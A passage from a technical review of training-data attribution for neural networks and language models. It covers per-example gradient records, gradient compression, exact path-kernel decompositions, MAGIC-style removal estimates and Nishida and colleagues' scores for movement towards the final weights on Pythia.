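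He used plain gradient descent, so each step splits into one share per passage:

new weights = old weights + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₂₀

Δⱼ = −(α / 700) × (sum of the gradients for passage j's 35 predictions)

Here α is the learning rate and 700 is the number of predictions in a batch. Training software normally adds up the gradients of a batch and returns only the total. Krzyzanowski had it return a separate loss for each passage, calculated and saved 20 separate gradients, and then summed them to update the weights.

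Each line of the resulting record gives a passage, a weight, a training step and the size of the shift. In the third pass through the data, for example, a passage that mentions "a rubber cover switch" raised one weight in the last layer by 0.008377. Adding up the shifts for one passage and one weight gives the passage's total contribution to that weight.

The record took up about 882 GB, or roughly 3 MB each time the model trained on a passage. At four bytes per number, that is about 750,000 weights. Because of their size, Krzyzanowski left out the two tables that convert words to lists of numbers and back. He put them at 784 million weights, which can't be right for a model with 12.2 million. With 28,000 words and 200 numbers per word, each table should have 5.6 million. The record therefore covers all the attention and MLP weights but only about 6 per cent of the model.

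### From shifts to words

At first, Krzyzanowski recorded one shift per weight for each whole batch, and he found no relationship between these shifts and the batch's text. A batch contains 700 words from 20 unrelated passages, and a large push on a weight from one passage can be canceled by opposite pushes from the others, so he needed a separate gradient for each passage.

There were still far too many shifts to examine, so he kept only the 1,000 largest in each training step, regardless of sign, and ignored weights outside the main attention and MLP matrices. For each weight, he then collected the passages that caused its large shifts and compared their words with those of the whole training text.

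Simple comparisons didn't work. When he ranked words by how much more frequent they were in the collected passages than in the full text, the top result for one weight was "gy", which was 31 times as frequent but had appeared only three times. When he ranked by raw count, he got "the", the comma, the full stop and "of", all about as frequent as usual. More elaborate statistics, such as the effect of deleting a word on the divergence between the two distributions, also favored either very rare words or very common ones.

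He settled on a rule with three steps:

1. Keep words that appear at least 20 times in the collected passages.
2. Of these, keep the 100 whose frequency is highest relative to the full text.
3. Of these, choose the three with the highest counts.

For the weight that had produced "gy", words such as "slam", "finals", "scoring" and "federer" now stood out, each six to ten times as frequent as in the full text. Passages about sport apparently caused many of the weight's large shifts.

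Krzyzanowski noticed that weights with large shifts often shared a column of their matrix, which meant they belonged to the same neuron, so he pooled the passages for all of a neuron's weights. To test whether the neuron was related to the chosen words, he set its output to zero, ran the model on the pooled passages again, and noted where the predicted next word changed.

### What the neurons did

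The method attributed training data to 46 neurons, and Krzyzanowski matched 23 of them to specific words. Those 23 are about 2 per cent of the 1,200 MLP neurons, by his count. In his notes, he calls the match "clear" for only four of the 23, and "light", "weak" or "partial" for many of the others.

The table gives three examples from the last layer. A case is a position in the text where the model predicted the word with the neuron on, with it off, or both. The fourth column gives the share of cases in which switching the neuron off changed the prediction.

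| Neuron | Word chosen by the rule | Cases | Predictions changed | Words the rule missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96, second MLP matrix | war | 232 | 56% | film (57%), brigade (56%) |
| 78, first MLP matrix | season | 130 | 14% | forces (14%) |
| 181, second MLP matrix | number | 24 | 75% | few (89%), single (74%), large (67%) |

In all the examples that Krzyzanowski printed for "war", the model predicted a placeholder for rare words when neuron 96 was on, and "war" when it was off. So in those sentences the neuron was keeping the model from predicting "war". Passages containing a word can cause large shifts in a neuron that makes the word less likely. The method ignores the sign of the shifts, so it doesn't distinguish such a neuron from one that makes the word more likely.

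The match was most complete for neuron 173, also in the last layer. Switching it off changed predictions involving 28 words, 18 of which the rule had selected in advance. This share was unusually high. Even in the second MLP matrix of the last layer, where the method did best, the rule had selected an average of about 14 per cent of the words whose predictions changed.

All 23 matched neurons were in the last layer. Switching off one neuron in the first layer changed predictions involving 330 words. The rule had chosen eight of those words, mostly digits. Krzyzanowski suggests that early neurons build features for later layers to use, which would make their effect on any particular word indirect.

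The method found nothing usable for attention heads, which work with relationships between words that word counts don't capture. The test also failed, because switching off units in the attention heads usually made the model predict the same word everywhere. Krzyzanowski thought he could make progress by starting from a known behaviour, such as by collecting all the passages with a closing parenthesis and looking for heads that help to match parentheses. He mentioned unpublished results of this kind on the funding page for a follow-up project, Manifund's *Scaling training process transparency*. He later reported an engineering bottleneck in scaling the method, and in 2024 he planned to spend the money on a related project about models with deliberately planted deceptive behaviour.

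Krzyzanowski also checked whether he could have found the "war" neuron without the training record. He measured how active each neuron in the last layer was on the word "war". Neuron 96 was in neither the top ten nor the bottom ten, and its activity on "war" looked much like its activity on other common words. The record therefore gave him information that activity levels alone did not. But a better comparison would be to switch off each of the 1,200 neurons in turn and see which ones affect "war". This needs only the finished model, and he might have found neuron 96 this way too.

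### Whether the passages built the neurons

Krzyzanowski treats switching neurons off as the ground truth for his method. This test shows that a neuron in the finished model affects a word, but it is harder to establish whether the collected passages gave the neuron that role.

The method can mislead when many small shifts cancel out larger ones. Suppose that 100 passages about war each raise a weight by 0.01, while 2,000 other passages each lower it by 0.0005, so the total change is zero. If only the shifts of 0.01 are among the largest 1,000 in their steps, the method will link the weight to war, even though training left the weight where it started.

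*Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation* describes a related opposition between the part of the gradient that raises the score of the correct next word and the part that lowers the scores of the wrong ones. As training goes on, reducing the loss along one part increases it along the other. These are parts of the gradient rather than separate passages, but their conflict makes it less safe to assume that a large push on the weights leaves a lasting change.

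Krzyzanowski accepts that the method needs better ways to identify changes that accumulate into structure. He suggests scaling each shift by the weight's value at the time, or comparing it with the same weight's other shifts. His record would also let him check more directly, by adding up each weight's signed shifts and seeing how much of the total came from the collected passages, but he doesn't report this sum.

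The opposite problem occurs when a change is too spread out to produce any large shifts. A model may represent a feature with a little activity in every neuron of a layer, and training could then build the feature through small changes to all the weights. Krzyzanowski concedes that his method couldn't tell such changes from noise. In principle, he could rewrite the shifts in terms of the feature's direction, just as rewriting the four-point regression in sums and differences separated the effects of its examples. But he would have to know the direction first, which he calls a chicken-and-egg problem.

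The rule for choosing words is also open to doubt. Krzyzanowski set its three thresholds to suit the data after other statistics had failed. The same passage also counts again each time the model trains on it, so a word that occurs only four times in the text could reach the minimum count of 20 over five passes. He replies that switching the neuron off provides an independent test. It is independent of the thresholds, but he ran it on the same passages that had produced the words, and he gives no figures for random neurons. The table shows that words the rule missed could change as often as the ones it chose.

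Some of the words may not be specific to their neurons. "Song", "united", "character" and "most" came up for both neuron 96 and neuron 135. Some passages may have large gradients for many weights, like the outliers that topped many lists in *RelatIF*. Comparing a neuron's passages with those behind other neurons' large shifts would be more informative than comparing them with the whole training text, which can't rule this out.

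Krzyzanowski did not retrain any model without the passages, so the effect of removing them is unknown. He mentions Koh and Liang's influence functions but sets them aside because calculating the curvature throughout training soon becomes impractical for language models. That is a good reason not to use the formula on a large model, but it doesn't rule out retraining a model of 12.2 million weights, which he could train on a single graphics card. If the model were trained without the passages about war, neuron 96 might no longer affect the word. Another neuron might take over its role. In that case, the passages would matter for the model's predictions, but their link to neuron 96 would be partly due to chance in that training run.

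### The cost for larger models

The size of a full record is the number of weights multiplied by the number of times the model trains on an example. Krzyzanowski estimated it for a model like GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 700 billion tokens of training text in passages of about 1,000 tokens. At 700 GB for each of the 700 million passages, the record would take up 490 exabytes, or 490 million terabytes. He argued that databases such as Google's Spanner could hold this much even without compression, and that the expense would be small if the record prevented serious failures. It would fill about 25 million 20-terabyte hard drives, so compression seems necessary.

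*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) compresses the gradient of each weight matrix to 2,048 numbers, then keeps only the sign of each number and one overall scale. For a model with 32 billion weights, this takes about 115.6 KB per training example, compared with 62.4 GB for the full gradient at two bytes per weight. At that rate, the compressed gradients for Krzyzanowski's 700 million passages would take up about 81 terabytes, plus some large tables that all the examples share.

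Computing the gradients is then a bigger obstacle than storing them. The same method takes 0.247 seconds per example on one Nvidia B200 chip, so 700 million passages would take more than five years. But training has to do much of this computation anyway, so it makes sense to save the gradients during training.

Nautival (2026), in *Traceprop*, does this for fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model. When a network multiplies a list of inputs by a matrix of weights, the gradient has a simple form. For the weight in row r and column c, it is

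sum over positions t of g(t, r) × a(t, c)

where a(t, c) is input c at position t, and g(t, r) is the rate at which the loss changes as output r at that position increases. Training computes both lists for every example before combining them. *Traceprop* copies them at that moment, shrinks each one with a small random matrix, and stores the product of the shrunken lists. If both lists shrink to eight numbers, as in the main speed tests, each weight matrix leaves a table of 64 numbers per example.

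On a model with 1 billion weights, this slowed training by 2.6 per cent, while LogIX, an existing tool, slowed it by 10.7 per cent in its fastest configuration. On a model with 6.9 billion weights, the slowdowns were 11.3 and 27.0 per cent respectively. The two models used different number formats, so these figures don't show how the slowdown grows with model size, and Nautival couldn't explain the increase.

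These runs used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. The record therefore covers only the added matrices, not how the model's billions of original weights got their values.

Nautival also tested whether the stored gradients predict the results of retraining on random subsets of the data. On a small model trained from scratch, *Traceprop* reached a correlation of 0.641 and LogIX 0.639. On a pretrained model with 160 million weights, all the methods' results were too close to noise to compare. In a search for mislabelled examples, gradient attribution did no better than using the length of each example's gradient, which takes much less computation.

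### What compression discards

Random projections, such as those in *Traceprop*, mix the weights together, so no stored number belongs to a particular weight. They work for attributing predictions because a prediction-level score is based on the dot product of two gradients, and random projection roughly preserves dot products. It preserves individual entries much less accurately.

Compressing a gradient adds an error that is usually too large to recover the entry for a single weight, though compressed gradients can still be compared with each other. Suppose a gradient has length 1 and covers a million weights, and a random matrix compresses it to 2,048 numbers. The error in an estimated dot product with another vector of length 1 is then around 1/√2,048, or 0.022. If two gradients have a cosine of 0.2, the error is about a ninth of the value, so the score is still useful. The entry for one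 weight is also a dot product, with a vector that has a 1 for that weight and 0 for all the others. But a typical entry is only 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001, so the error is about 22 times the value, and only an exceptionally large entry would stand out. Because the records keep each matrix separate, they can still show roughly how strongly an example affected a whole matrix, but not which neuron it affected.

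*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers ways to avoid this loss. Its software library can save the two lists for each matrix without shrinking them, and the formula above then gives the exact gradient for any weight. The lists take less space than the gradient when passages are short and matrices are large. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 and a passage of 512 tokens, they need an eighth of the space. Saving them would have cut Krzyzanowski's 882 GB to about a third. For a model the size of GPT-3 the total would still be enormous, but the library can also record only selected layers, which would suit a researcher who already has a particular neuron in mind.

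The other option is a random mask, which keeps the exact gradient for a random selection of weights and discards the rest. In one test, Liu and colleagues kept 8,192 weights per matrix. The library can record 560 matrices in their study's 111-billion-weight model, so a mask of this size would keep about one weight in 24,000. Storing the gradients at four bytes each would take around 18 MB per example, or 13 petabytes for 700 million passages.

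Liu and colleagues need masks because most developers now train language models with Adam or a variant, which divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients. This calculation is different for every weight, so it can't be done once a projection has mixed the weights together. It also depends on the current state of training, which is another reason to record during the run. Since an example's gradient affects the divisor as well as the step, an Adam update doesn't split exactly into one share per example, whereas Krzyzanowski's updates did.

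The library attaches to existing training programs without changes to their code. Liu and colleagues report that capturing gradients adds almost no overhead in their fine-tuning example, but most of their timings measure how fast the library scores examples, not how much it slows training. Using projected gradients on four Nvidia H200 chips, it scored 613 passages per second for a model with 0.5 billion weights and 6.9 per second for the one with 111 billion.

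They also compared scores with retraining, which Krzyzanowski had not done. They removed each of 50 passages in turn, repeated the training run, and measured the change in loss on 64 other passages. For GPT-2, with 124 million weights, the scores from full gradients had an average rank correlation of 0.845 with the measured changes. Scores from masks of 8,192 weights per layer were more accurate than scores from masks of 512 on all three models they tested. These tests all measured changes in loss, so they don't show how well the records predict the effect of removing a passage on any particular weight.

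## Splitting one prediction by example and by weight

A researcher can multiply each weight change in Krzyzanowski's record by an output's sensitivity to that weight to get the change's contribution to the output. These contributions add up to the output's total change over training, so they divide a single prediction among examples, weights and steps at once.

### The path-kernel identity

Let f be the model's output for a query. A small change in the weights changes f by the sum, over all the weights, of the sensitivity ∂f/∂wⱼ times the change in wⱼ. Under gradient descent with learning rate α, the change in wⱼ at each step is itself a sum over examples, in which example i's share is Δᵢⱼ = −α ∂Lᵢ/∂wⱼ. Putting one sum inside the other and adding up the steps gives

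change in f ≈ sum over steps, examples i and weights j of (∂f/∂wⱼ) × Δᵢⱼ

This split is exact for a linear model. Suppose the four-point regression starts with both weights at 0 and a learning rate of 0.1. The loss is now half the squared error, and each step sums the four gradients instead of averaging them. Example a has input (1, 1) and target 2, so in the first step it adds 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to each weight. Example c has input (1, −1) and target 3, so it adds 0.3 to w₁ and −0.3 to w₂. For the query (1, 1), the prediction's sensitivity to each weight is 1. Example a therefore contributes 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 to the prediction and c contributes 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, although c moved each weight more.

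| Example | Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ | Contribution at (1, 1) | Contribution at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| c | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| d | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The two columns of weight changes form the weight-level table. Over a longer run, each entry is the sum of Δᵢⱼ over the steps and doesn't depend on a query. The last two columns form the prediction-level table, where each entry is the sum of the products over weights and steps. Summing the products over examples and steps instead gives each weight's share of the prediction. At (1, 1), w₁ contributes 1.0 and w₂ contributes 0.2. All these figures track contributions during training, not the effects of removing examples.

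Like the removal effects on the weights, the shares by weight depend on how the model is written. If one weight multiplies (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and the other multiplies (x₁ − x₂)/√2, every example's contribution to every prediction stays the same. But a's 0.4 now comes entirely through the first weight, and c's contributions of 0.3 and −0.3 at (1, 1) both become 0.

In a network, the effect of a weight change on the output also depends on when the change happens. Suppose the output is w², and one example moves w from 1 to 2 before another moves it from 2 to 3. Both examples move the weight by 1, but the first raises the output by 3 and the second by 5. Attributing a prediction to examples therefore requires the weight changes at each step, not just their totals.

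The identity gets its name from grouping the products by example. Example i's contribution at one step is the product of the learning rate, the rate at which the loss falls as the model's output for i rises, and the dot product of the output's gradients for the query and for i. This is 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4 for a and 0.1 × 3 × 0 = 0 for c. The dot product measures how similarly the model treats the two inputs, and a similarity measure used this way is called a kernel. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, added up the dot products along the weights' path during training and named the result the path kernel. He proved that, as the learning rate shrinks towards zero, the trained model's output becomes its starting output plus a weighted sum of the path kernels between the query and each training example.

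Domingos concluded that a network's weights are a "superposition" of its training examples. He also argued that deep learning relies on predefined features, namely gradients, and doesn't discover new representations. The second claim is doubtful, because the path kernel depends on the course of training, so nobody can write it down beforehand. His sum also differs from an ordinary kernel machine, as he acknowledges, because its coefficients depend on the query. Neither point matters for attribution, which needs only the sum.

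### Making the sum exact

Real training takes steps of finite size, and the sensitivities change during each one. For the output w², the sensitivity at the start of each step is 2w. Using this value would give the two examples contributions of 2 and 4, a total of 6, but the output rose by 8. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) removes this error by averaging the sensitivity along the straight line between the weights before and after the step, while keeping each example's gradient fixed at the value that produced the step. The average sensitivities for w² are 3 and 5, which give the correct total of 8.

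Their formula covers plain gradient descent. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) extends it to AdamW, a variant of Adam. AdamW moves the weights by a decaying average of past gradients, so an example gets a share of the step in which it appeared and of later steps. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay), and *ExPLAIND* puts this shrinkage in a separate term that is not attributed to any example.

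As in Adam, each weight's step also has a divisor that depends on recent gradients. Eichin and colleagues fix this divisor at its value from the training run and split only the numerator. The shares then add up exactly, but they leave out each example's effect on the divisor.

They compute the average sensitivity by evaluating it at points along each step. With 100 points per step, the sums reproduced every classification made by three networks. With ten, the sums matched 99.7 and 99.8 per cent of the classifications made by two image networks, but only 74.8 per cent of those made by a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models). These results confirm that the arithmetic works, but not that the shares are fair, because any other division of the same steps among the examples would add up to the same output.

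The evidence for the shares by weight is better. Eichin and colleagues ranked the weights of a digit classifier by their contributions and set all but the highest-ranked to zero, leaving the output layer unchanged. When they removed between 70 and 99 per cent of the weights, the accuracy was similar to that of an established pruning method that retrains the network as it prunes. The outputs also stayed closer to those of the original network than the established method's outputs did.

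### Which components and data mattered when

Eichin and colleagues used the method to study grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and much later starts to get new cases right. They trained a one-layer transformer on 4,000 sums of the form a + b modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. By about step 800, its training accuracy was nearly perfect. Its accuracy on new sums was still close to zero at that point and reached 100 per cent at step 1,939.

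The last layer (the decoder), which turns the network's internal numbers into an answer, contributed most during memorization. The contributions of the attention and middle layers peaked next, and then the decoder's peaked again. Towards the end, the contribution of the embedding layer, which turns the input symbols into numbers, kept rising while the other layers' contributions fell, and weight decay had more influence than the training examples. Eichin and colleagues suggest that the middle layers first learned a general way to represent the sums, and that the outer layers then adapted to it.

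They tested this by copying the attention layer and the first middle layer from the trained network into a new network with random values everywhere else. The new network generalized within 200 steps without first memorizing the data. Copying the attention layer alone also worked. This test supports their account of the components better than the shares alone could, because it intervenes on the network.

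The shares by example also changed. After memorization, a training sum's influence on a test sum through the decoder began to vary periodically with the difference between their answers. The period was about 2 at first, so training sums had a strong influence when their answers differed from the test sum's by an even number. The period grew longer as training continued. By the end, the similarity between the decoder's influence patterns for different test sums approximately followed a cosine with a period of 113, which matches the task.

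A second study covered EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. Up to about step 60,000, changes in the MLP layers accounted for most of the fall in loss. After that, the attention layers and the layers nearer the input became more important. But Eichin and colleagues didn't have the original training steps, so they drew a new batch of 3,072 text sequences and simulated one update from each of 37 published checkpoints. They also added up the gradients of all the sequences first, so the study divides changes in loss by weight and by checkpoint but not by example.

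These shortcuts are necessary because completely dividing one of the arithmetic transformer's predictions would take about 90 trillion numbers, as the model has roughly 100,000 weights and 115 possible outputs. Even with sums in place of the full set of products, applying the method to the transformer and an image network took about 20 hours on an Nvidia H200 chip, whereas training and retraining the models took less than five hours on part of an older A100. In one test on a digit classifier, a sum over the most important 60 per cent of steps reproduced the predictions accurately. For EuroLLM, the calculation took about 15 minutes per checkpoint on an H100.

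### Why an exact account can predict removal badly

Eichin and colleagues also checked whether an example's total contribution predicts how the model behaves when trained without it. They used the linear datamodeling score, the usual measure for this. To compute it, researchers remove random subsets of the training data, retrain the model each time, and calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For a network that tells cats from dogs, with half the data removed, ExPLAIND scored 0.06. Two established methods, TracIn and TRAK, each scored 0.05. TracIn compares gradients directly, while TRAK compares compressed gradients after correcting for curvature. On handwritten digits, TRAK did better than ExPLAIND except when only 0.1 per cent of the data was removed.

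A second step of the regression shows one reason for such low scores. The prediction at (1, 1) rises from 1.2 to 1.92, and a contributes 0.16 of the increase, bringing its running account to 0.56. If a is missing from the start, the prediction after two steps is 1.44, so removing a lowers the prediction by only 0.48. Without a, the prediction is further from b's target after the first step, so b contributes 0.08 more in the second. The running account doesn't include this change because it uses b's contribution from the run with a.

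*MAGIC*, by Ilyas and Engstrom, includes such responses. It starts with the gradient of the query's loss at the final weights and works backwards through the training run. At each step, it calculates how changing each example's emphasis would have affected the final loss through that update. It then uses the loss's sensitivity to the weights after the step to calculate its sensitivity to the weights before the step, accounting for how different weights would have produced different gradients. This gives an exact derivative, which estimates removal effects well if the change in the data is small. In the two-step regression, a is a quarter of the data, so removing it is a large change, and the derivative gives 0.40 when the true effect is 0.48.

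When Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1 per cent of the training data, *MAGIC* scored 0.96 for an image classifier, while the best existing method scored about 0.25. For a language model with 2 billion weights, fine-tuned on instructions, *MAGIC* scored 0.97 and existing methods did no better than chance. The scores fell as they removed more data, so ExPLAIND's 0.06 with half the data removed isn't directly comparable.

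Each query with this method takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's emphasis doesn't greatly alter the derivative, and many standard training procedures aren't. Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting with a few hundred ordinary training steps is enough to fix this, but the derivative then doesn't cover the data used in those steps.

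### Cheaper passes and shorter runs

Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by running the backward pass on mixtures of queries, chosen so that a few passes capture as much as possible about the separate queries. With 50 passes for 500 queries, their method SPELL scored 0.34 on an image classifier and 0.39 on a small language model. Separate passes for all 500 queries scored 0.91 and 0.995, so SPELL loses most of the accuracy in exchange for running a tenth of the backward passes. Random mixtures did worse, at 0.25 and 0.32.

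The second method, MAGE, aims to recover the table of influences itself. With 100 passes on the image classifier, its relative error was only 0.16, but its datamodeling score was 0.34, below SPELL's 0.45. Queries with large influences dominate the relative error, while the datamodeling score counts every query equally, so a table with low overall error can still be inaccurate for many individual queries.

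A backward pass could in principle also start from a single weight and fill in that weight's column of the weight-level table. Chen and colleagues also use forward passes, which predict how every weight would respond to a chosen change in the data. But their retraining tests compare losses and don't measure how accurately either pass predicts changes in the weights.

These results for language models came from fine-tuning. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied *MAGIC* to models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. For a model with 86 million weights, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent with each step back through the run. Over 30,518 steps, this would multiply it by more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7 per cent of the scores were infinite or undefined. Limiting the size of the derivative gave usable numbers, but the datamodeling scores for two runs were only 0.22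 and 0.17, close to chance.

Shorter stretches of training worked much better. For a model with 152 million weights, Lee and colleagues tested four 100-step windows, ranging from before the model could solve a type of arithmetic problem to when it could solve most of them. Scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 and were lowest as the skill first appeared. Comparing gradients at a single checkpoint gave scores near zero on the same tests. On the smaller model, a 400-step window scored −0.08, although the batch size also differed. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) also identifies the learning rate and the length of the run as the factors that control one kind of error in related methods, though it doesn't cover *MAGIC*.

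Even an accurate score may apply to only one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer, the new rankings of the same blocks of text correlated with the originals at 0.09 at most. Patterns across types of data were more stable. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were two to three times as common among the most helpful and most harmful 5 per cent of blocks as in the whole data set. In separate deletion tests, removing the worked examples left the model solving none of 200 test problems, while removing the same amount of random data left it solving 148. The worked examples had the same format as the test problems, so the model may have needed them to learn the format as well as the arithmetic.

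### Which weights carry the influence

Influence scores based on the finished model can also be divided by layer. Koh and Liang's second formula is a sum over weights, which splits into one part per layer if the approximate Hessian treats each layer separately. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) examined how influence was distributed across the layers of language models, using EK-FAC, an approximation to the curvature that works for models with billions of weights.

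Some layers may give more reliable scores than others. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) separately measured how well the gradients from each part of a network predict the effects of removing training examples. They fine-tuned an image generator, Stable Diffusion, and divided the trained weights into 128 groups. The best predictions came from two of the later blocks, which enlarge the image, while many groups in the shallower blocks predicted almost nothing. Adding the scores from all groups with equal weight therefore mixes useful scores with noise.

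Li and colleagues give each group a multiplier:

score = m₁ × (score from group 1) + m₂ × (score from group 2) + …

Nobody knows the correct scores, so they start with the ranking from an existing method. They adjust the multipliers to raise the average score of the top examples relative to the overall size of the scores, then update the ranking and repeat. This usually takes less than a minute, because they need to calculate each group's scores only once. The table shows datamodeling scores on queries not used to learn the multipliers.

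| Model | Attribution method | Equal multipliers | Learned multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, images | TracIn | 0.114 | 0.239 |
| ResNet-18, images | TRAK | 0.169 | 0.233 |
| ViT-B/16, images | TracIn | 0.097 | 0.176 |
| ViT-B/16, images | TRAK | 0.148 | 0.167 |
| GPT-2 small, text | TracIn | 0.063 | 0.092 |
| GPT-2 small, text | TRAK | 0.127 | 0.146 |
| GPT-2 small, text | EK-FAC | 0.151 | 0.183 |

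The multipliers helped TracIn most on the image classifiers, where it overtook TRAK. Unlike TRAK, TracIn doesn't correct for curvature, and the multipliers may partly make up for that. These methods still score far below *MAGIC*, but they don't need a backward pass through the training run for each query.

Different groups also carried information about different parts of an image. Li and colleagues trained the generator on pictures with known subjects, styles and backgrounds, then learned separate multipliers for each. For subjects they hadn't used to learn the multipliers, the share of the ten top-ranked training images that showed the right subject rose from 19.4 to 50.6 per cent. The share with the right style rose from 61.8 to 73.0 per cent, and with the right background from 17.5 to 26.6 per cent.

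Because the multipliers are learned from an existing ranking, they can reproduce its mistakes, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The retraining tests independently check only the total score. A large multiplier means that a layer's gradients are useful for ranking examples, not that training changed that layer most or that the layer contributed most to the prediction.

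## Measuring movement towards the final weights

Attributing a prediction to training examples requires choosing a prediction first. This is awkward for a language model, which developers train for many tasks at once. No single test set represents all those tasks, and early in training a model may have learned part of a skill without being able to solve any test problem. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores examples without choosing a prediction. An example's score is how much its update reduces the squared distance between the model's current weights and its weights at the end of training.

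### The score and its parts

Write θ for the weights before a training step, Δ for the change made in that step and θ* for the final weights. The step's score is

‖θ* − θ‖² − ‖θ* − θ − Δ‖²

Multiplying out the second square gives ‖θ* − θ‖² − 2Δᵀ(θ* − θ) + ‖Δ‖². The squared distances cancel, leaving

score = 2Δᵀ(θ* − θ) − ‖Δ‖²

Suppose the current weights θ are (0, 0) and the final weights θ* are (3, 4), so the squared distance between them is 25. The update (0.3, 0.4) points straight towards θ* and scores 2 × (0.9 + 1.6) − 0.25 = 4.75. The update (0.4, −0.3) has the same length but is perpendicular to that direction, so it scores 2 × (1.2 − 1.2) − 0.25 = −0.25. The score is negative because the update moves the model slightly further from θ*.

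The scores of all the steps add up to the squared distance between the starting and final weights. Each score can also be split into one part per weight. Of the 4.75, 1.71 comes from the first weight and 3.04 from the second. But Nishida and colleagues add these parts together, so each example gets one number, as with Cook's distance.

To divide a step among the examples in its batch, they assume plain gradient descent, in which example k supplies a share Δₖ of the step:

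score of example k = 2Δₖᵀ(θ* − θ) − ΔₖᵀΔ

These scores add up to the score of the whole step. The second term depends on the rest of the batch. For example, if a batch contains two copies of the update (0.3, 0.4), each copy scores 4.5 instead of 4.75, because together they cover more of the remaining distance.

The final weights are themselves the result of the updates, so θ* − θ equals Δ plus the sum of all later steps. Writing R for that sum turns the formula into

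score of example k = ΔₖᵀΔ + 2ΔₖᵀR

An example therefore scores well if its update points in a similar direction to the updates from the rest of its batch and from later training. This means the way the score is defined partly guarantees positive scores. *No Wrong Turns* (2023) found that training steps almost always have a positive cosine with the direction to the final weights, and notes that the last step of plain gradient descent must have a cosine of 1 because it goes straight to the final weights.

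Public training runs don't come with the weights from every step. For an example used between two saved checkpoints, θ₁ and θ₂, Nishida and colleagues use

score of example k ≈ 2Δₖᵀ(θ* − θ₁) − Δₖᵀ(θ₂ − θ₁)

and compute Δₖ from the example's gradient at θ₁. The right-hand side equals 2Δₖᵀ(θ* − m), where m is the midpoint between the checkpoints. So the formula measures progress from the middle of the interval with a gradient from its start.

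### Eighteen training runs

The method needs a model with many checkpoints and a known order of training data. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) provides a family of language models with 154 checkpoints each and a tool for reconstructing every training batch. Nishida and colleagues used six of these models, with 70 million to 12 billion weights, trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, a public collection of English text. They added 12 runs from *PolyPythias* (2025), which repeats the training of the smaller models with different random seeds. Nine of these runs used the model with 160 million weights and three used the one with 410 million.

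Each training example was a passage of 2,048 tokens, and each step used 1,024 passages. Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, with about a million passages used in between. Nishida and colleagues scored 1,000 randomly chosen passages from each interval.

For the model with 1.4 billion weights, the average score peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000 and then declined. Until about step 70,000, at most about 1 per cent of passages had negative scores, meaning they moved the model away from its final weights. This share rose to about 6 per cent around step 90,000 and 8 to 10 per cent near the end. The falling learning rate doesn't explain the rise, because it shortens updates without reversing their direction. Repeated data can't explain the start of the rise either. The deduplicated text has 207 billion tokens, so the second pass began only around step 99,000.

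In the four-point regression, negative scores appear even though training works as it should. Example a has a target of 2 at (1, 1), where the final prediction is 3. After three of the gradient descent steps described earlier, the prediction has reached 2.35, and from then on a moves the weights away from their final values while b moves them closer. Yet removing a would change the final weights, so a negative score late in training doesn't mean that an example is bad. In the language model, the share may have risen partly because, for more and more of the passages, the weights had passed the point that suited them.

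Difficult passages scored relatively high in the middle of training. Nishida and colleagues measured difficulty by perplexity, or how badly the finished 12-billion-weight model predicted each passage. After they rescaled the scores within each interval to make them positive, the most difficult fifth of the passages accounted for about 20 per cent of the total early in training and 25 per cent in the middle, while the easiest fifth's share fell from 20 to 15 per cent. Difficult passages may simply have longer gradients, which make a positive score larger even if they point no more directly towards the final weights.

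### From literature to science

The researchers compared topics by sorting passages into 26 domains with an automatic classifier and taking 100 from each domain per interval. They then looked at the 5 per cent with the highest scores and the 5 per cent with the lowest.

In the 1.4-billion-weight model, passages about science and computing made up much of the lowest group during the first half of training. Later they became rarer in the lowest group and more common in the highest, while literature became more common in the lowest. Between steps 4,000 and 5,000, for example, the ten lowest passages included code for a web page menu. In the next interval, the ten highest included a transcript of a conversation. Around step 107,000, the ten highest included a passage about scientific simulations, and the ten lowest included a hospital scene from a story.

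This shift differed between model sizes, though Nishida and colleagues call it broadly consistent across the runs. The change in the lowest group appeared in all four models with at least 410 million weights. In the two smaller models, science and computing passages became more common in the lowest group towards the end, perhaps because small models go through the same phases more slowly. The highest groups showed no common trend across the six sizes.

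Among models of the same size, the patterns changed little with the random seed, except in one run where training failed. The results for domains are therefore not an accident of a single run. Changing the order of the data made somewhat more difference than changing the starting weights.

### Checking the approximation and the endpoint

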